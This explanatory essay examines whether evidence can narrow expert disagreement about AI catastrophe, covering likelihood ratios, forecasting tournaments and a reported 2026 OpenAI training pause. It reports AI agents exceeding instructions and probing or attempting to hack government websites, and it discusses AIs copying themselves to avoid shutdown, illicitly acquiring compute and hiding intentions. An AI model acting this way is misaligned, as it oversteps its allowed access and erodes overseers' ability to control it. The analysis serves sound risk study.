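Incident reports, audits and outside testing will provide more information about AI, but people whose estimates of catastrophe differ widely may still disagree just as widely after reading it. Our uncertainty about AI is large but ordinary, like a doctor's before a scan, unless evidence can't bring those estimates closer together. In that case it is radical, because neither data nor any accepted theory favours one estimate over another.

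### How evidence changes a credence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Converting a credence to odds in favour, multiplying by the likelihood ratio and converting back gives the updated credence.

Suppose one person has a 1% credence in catastrophe and another has 50%, which are odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 1. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. This multiplies their odds by ten, to 10 to 99 and 10 to 1, so their credences rise to about 9% and 91%. Evidence that is equally likely either way changes neither credence, however dramatic it is.

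| Likelihood ratio of all the evidence | Credence of someone who starts at 1% | Credence of someone who starts at 50% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.01% | 1% | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.1% | 9% | 9 |
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| 10 | 9% | 91% | 82 |
| 100 | 50% | 99% | 49 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% | 9 |

In every row the second person's odds are 99 times the first person's. Their estimates come close together only when the evidence is strong enough to push both near 0 or 100%, and on the way to 100% they first move further apart. Weak pieces of evidence can add up, since three independent pieces with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 1,000. But the table uses the same ratio for both people, and in arguments about AI people often disagree about the ratio.

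### An argument that the data cannot decide

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the kind of evidence we have will not lead the two sides to similar estimates. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same figure on the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because each new observation of an asteroid's orbit rules out some possible paths, so astronomers who start with different guesses reach similar estimates. In contrast, the essay argues that an estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe mostly reflects the framework used to produce it.

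Its example begins with a recent paper in which Nick Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which AGI is more like an asteroid heading for Earth. Someone who thinks in terms of surgery may find it easy to describe futures in which institutions manage the danger, while someone who thinks in terms of an asteroid finds it easy to describe doom. Both would have expected AI to become more capable without having ended the world so far. The likelihood ratio between their views is therefore close to 1, and another year without a catastrophe barely changes their estimates.

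The essay connects this to partial identification, a term from the economist Charles Manski for cases where data limit an answer to a range but cannot narrow it further. Suppose you ask 100 people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes, 80 reply, and 20 of those say yes. The share of cheats among all 100 is between 20%, if none of the people who didn't answer cheated, and 40%, if all of them did. Asking a million people would leave the range just as wide if a fifth of them still didn't answer. Picking a number inside the range requires an assumption about those people. An imprecise credence is also a range, but it describes a person's beliefs rather than the answers consistent with the data.

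The essay uses two ideal reasoners to show how far apart two frameworks can end up. They write their theories as computer programs in different languages, and each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability. Suppose pessimistic theories, on which AI is very dangerous, are ten bits shorter than reassuring ones in the first reasoner's language and ten bits longer in the second's. The first reasoner then starts with odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the pessimistic theories, and the second starts with the same odds against them. If all the evidence so far can shift these odds by a factor of eight at most, each reasoner still prefers the theories they initially favoured by at least 128 to 1. If the pessimistic theories put the chance of catastrophe at 60% and the reassuring ones at 1%, the first reasoner's estimate is at least 59.5% and the second's is at most 1.5%.

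The essay also argues that a single event can push the two sides in opposite directions. Suppose a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. One side concludes that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, while the other sees a warning that will prompt governments to act in time.

If new events often push the two sides further apart, more evidence may not bring them to agreement. Suppose they start ten steps apart and each event moves them one step closer or one step further apart. If 30% of events push them apart, they will need about 25 events on average to agree. If 45% do, they will need about 100, and if more than half do, they may never agree.

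### What it proves and what it assumes

The essay proves that if the evidence is weak, two reasoners with opposite leanings will give very different totals. It also proves that the gap between them cannot exceed the length of the translation from one language into the other. This limit is loose because each bit of translation allows the odds to differ by another factor of two, so even a 100-bit translation leaves room for almost any disagreement.

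The essay assumes that the evidence is weak. Its appendix states this as a condition that a problem may or may not meet, but the main text treats it as a proven fact about AI, and even says that a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out the priors. That could be true only of a theory in which AI was never dangerous during those years. If a pessimist thinks advanced AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of a thousand safe years is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, far below one in a billion billion, so surviving them would refute the pessimist's theory. The essay's assumption is more plausible for the years before AI becomes powerful enough to be a threat, because both sides expect to survive those years.

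Nobody has written either framework as a program, so nobody knows how many bits separate them. The essay also concedes in a footnote that Bostrom did not claim to know the probability of doom. He tried values from 1% to 99%, and his disagreement with Yudkowsky is mainly about how to make the decision. Even if two people committed to different frameworks would never agree, an undecided reader who takes both seriously can give weight to each.

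People often define an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, because humanity might recover the next day. The essay proves that any program that sorts simulated futures into "doom" and "not doom" will get some of them wrong, because it has to stop somewhere, and that reducing the errors takes information that neither computation nor data can supply. But the minimum error that the theorem guarantees halves with every bit added to the program, so it doesn't rule out a fairly short program that misclassifies only a negligible share of futures. The author also suspects that reasoners with different languages would settle on different definitions of doom, but could not prove it and asked readers for help.

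Forecasters can set a time limit for judging whether a collapse is unrecoverable. In its joint project, the Forecasting Research Institute counted a collapse as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million. In principle, someone could apply this definition after a finite wait, though it leaves out a future in which people live comfortably but never regain power.

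### Whether everyday knowledge already helps

In the comments, a reader imagined a planet that no meteor had ever hit. If its inhabitants saw a rock the size of the Moon heading straight for them, they could use physics to work out what would happen, even without a precedent. The reader thought AI was similar, because arguments about doom depend on beliefs about algorithms, economics and politics, and there is plenty of evidence about all three. In the reader's view, an ideal reasoner with enough patience could resolve the dispute using only what we know today.

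The author agreed about the meteor, because everyone accepts the physics of collisions. With AI, the two sides disagree about the mechanism. Even a huge amount of data does not help if both theories predict it, and unlimited computing power cannot supply the missing evidence. The author added that even with a perfect simulation of the future, people would still argue over whether the result counted as doom.

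I can't be settled by mathematics whether the two theories really do predict the same things.

Some pessimists expect that as AI systems improve, engineers will find it harder to notice and correct the wrong goals that training produces, while some optimists expect it to get easier. Researchers can test both expectations on current systems, as they did with the AI that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. A theorist who keeps adding exceptions to fit the results makes the theory longer, which counts against it under the essay's own rule. But the author has a point that we can learn about far more capable systems from today's only if they behave alike, and optimists and pessimists disagree about whether they do.

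Our uncertainty is large but shrinking on questions such as how fast AI improves, how training shapes behaviour and how companies respond to trouble. It is closest to radical about whether people could control systems far more capable than themselves, since nobody has ever seen such a system.

### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the news came hours after the company disclosed several incidents from the summer. Its agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites, in one case by posting public information elsewhere online. OpenAI promised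 to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". By late October it had resumed, after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

A pessimist will see a failure of control, because a model at one of the best-funded AI companies in the world did something its makers had not allowed. This was also the company's second pause in three months. The month before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

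An optimist will see institutions doing their job. The company stopped, warned the agencies involved and changed how it trains its models, and no serious harm came to light. A pessimist can answer that the company chose when to stop and restart, and that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The pessimist and the optimist may agree about more than it seems. Suppose both start with a 10% credence in catastrophe, and both think a breach like this is more likely, and a company stopping to fix the problem less likely, in a world heading for catastrophe. The pessimist gives the breach a likelihood ratio of 3 and the response a ratio of 0.8. The product is 2.4, which raises the pessimist's credence to 21%. The optimist gives them ratios of 1.2 and 0.4. The product is 0.48, which lowers the optimist's credence to 5%. Their credences moved in opposite directions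 because they weighed the two facts differently, and they could debate the weight of each fact separately.

Later events should also help. If the new controls work, such incidents should become rarer even as the models improve. Another pause would be less informative, because OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again, and either side could claim to have predicted it.

### The search for decisive questions

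People can avoid arguing over an event afterwards by agreeing beforehand on what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, in a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. The joint project included 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. People in the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended the concerned experts.

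Over eight weeks, the two groups looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. The discussion settled little of their disagreement, and their median estimates ended at 0.12% and 20%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. The institute calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

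Sceptics could not have expected much more than that, because a credence has to equal the weighted average of the credences that might replace it. Someone at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance (0.12 ÷ 20) to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 20%. If they thought such evidence was likely, they would already be more worried. The concerned group could expect larger changes. Someone at 20% could give up to an 80% chance to ending up as calm as the sceptics, if the evidence were good enough. Nobody found a question for 2030 that came close to being that decisive.

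The institute also calculated how far a fairly informative question would move each side's estimates. A concerned person at 25% might see a 20% chance of a reassuring development that would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and would rise to 29.7% if it did not happen. A sceptic at 1% might see a 20% chance of an alarming development that would raise their estimate to 3.4%, and would otherwise drop to 0.4%. At least half the participants on each side had a question about this informative for them, but usually not the same one. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Neither side expected to learn much from AI's economic effects in the next few years.

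The sceptics wanted demonstrations, while the concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates* treats this difference as one of the main sources of disagreement about AI. The difference also makes it hard for the two groups to agree on likelihood ratios, since the concerned group counts a good argument as evidence and the sceptics hardly do.

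In other fields, scientists who work with their opponents often stay unconvinced too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The purpose of adversarial collaboration, according to Mellers, Yuan and colleagues in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, is for opponents to design a decisive experiment together. Scientists in those fields can at least do that, but nobody can run such an experiment for human extinction.

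Superforecasters and experts have been about equally accurate so far, so track records have not settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to use questions that resolve in 2030 to learn whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term risks from those who forecast less well.

### What the experts disagree about

More information might bring experts closer together if they disagree because some of them have never heard the arguments. Field found some support for this explanation in a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. They fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and those who saw it as an agent that might develop drives of its own. The least worried experts tended to know least about AI safety research. About 63% of all the experts had never heard of, or knew only the name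 of, "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's idea that AI systems with almost any goal would seek survival and resources.

Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and many of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme on AI safety. The survey also does not show that knowledge causes worry, because worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Unfamiliarity probably explains only part of the disagreement, since the sceptics in the joint project knew the other side's arguments well and still hardly changed their estimates.

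Koçak and colleagues compared 7,526 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments made on the Lex Fridman podcast about existential risk, to identify the sources of disagreement. On average, about 40% of the basic disagreements in a pair were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way. But they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

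These figures come from AI systems that sorted the remarks of guests on a single podcast, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The pattern partly supports the essay on non-canonical probabilities, since opponents who agree about the present cannot settle much of their dispute by citing present facts. Koçak and colleagues are more hopeful, because they think research can narrow disagreements about causes and forecasts can change as evidence comes in. Forecasts about the pace of progress are easier to update this way than forecasts about extinction.

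### Agreeing in advance on warning signs

The essay proposes that the two sides agree on a precursor, an observable event that would have to happen before a catastrophe. Its example is an AI system that illicitly acquires $100 million in computing resources without human help. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on which way the event should move their estimates. Otherwise one would call it proof of danger and the other a useful warning, as with OpenAI's pause.

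Suppose they agree that there is a 60% chance of seeing this by 2035 if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 5% chance if it is not. If this happens by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.05, or 12. If it does not, the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42.

| Starting credence | If the AI acquires the resources by 2035 | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 75% | 10% |

The 19-point gap would shrink to about 9 points if the agreed precursor did not occur. If it did occur, the gap would grow to 64 points, but the sceptic's estimate would be eleven times as high as before, and both sides would know why. Agreeing on several precursors that do not all depend on the same cause could bring the two estimates much closer.

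Getting the two sides to accept those percentages would be hard. A pessimist may expect AI systems to gain power through computers that companies willingly give them, which would require no theft. A pessimist who expects the theft only shortly before a catastrophe in 2060 would learn almost nothing if it hadn't happened by 2035. An AI that hides its intentions might also hide the theft, so a lack of reports would be weaker evidence than knowing that no theft had occurred.

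They could also disagree about whether the event had occurred. Condon reports that Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, and that OpenAI had not confirmed this. Two people who had agreed to update on "an attempted attack by an AI agent" would have to argue about whose agents they were and whether anyone had told them to do it. An agreement would need to name a judge as well as an event. METR had that role in the joint project's question, but a reader still wanted to know how hard the copying had to be. Restarting its own copies on a company's machines is much easier for an AI than spreading to secured computers elsewhere.

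Developers might also train their models to pass the agreed test, which would make a pass less reassuring. The rivals could reduce this problem by leaving some tests to outsiders who keep the details secret until they have run them.
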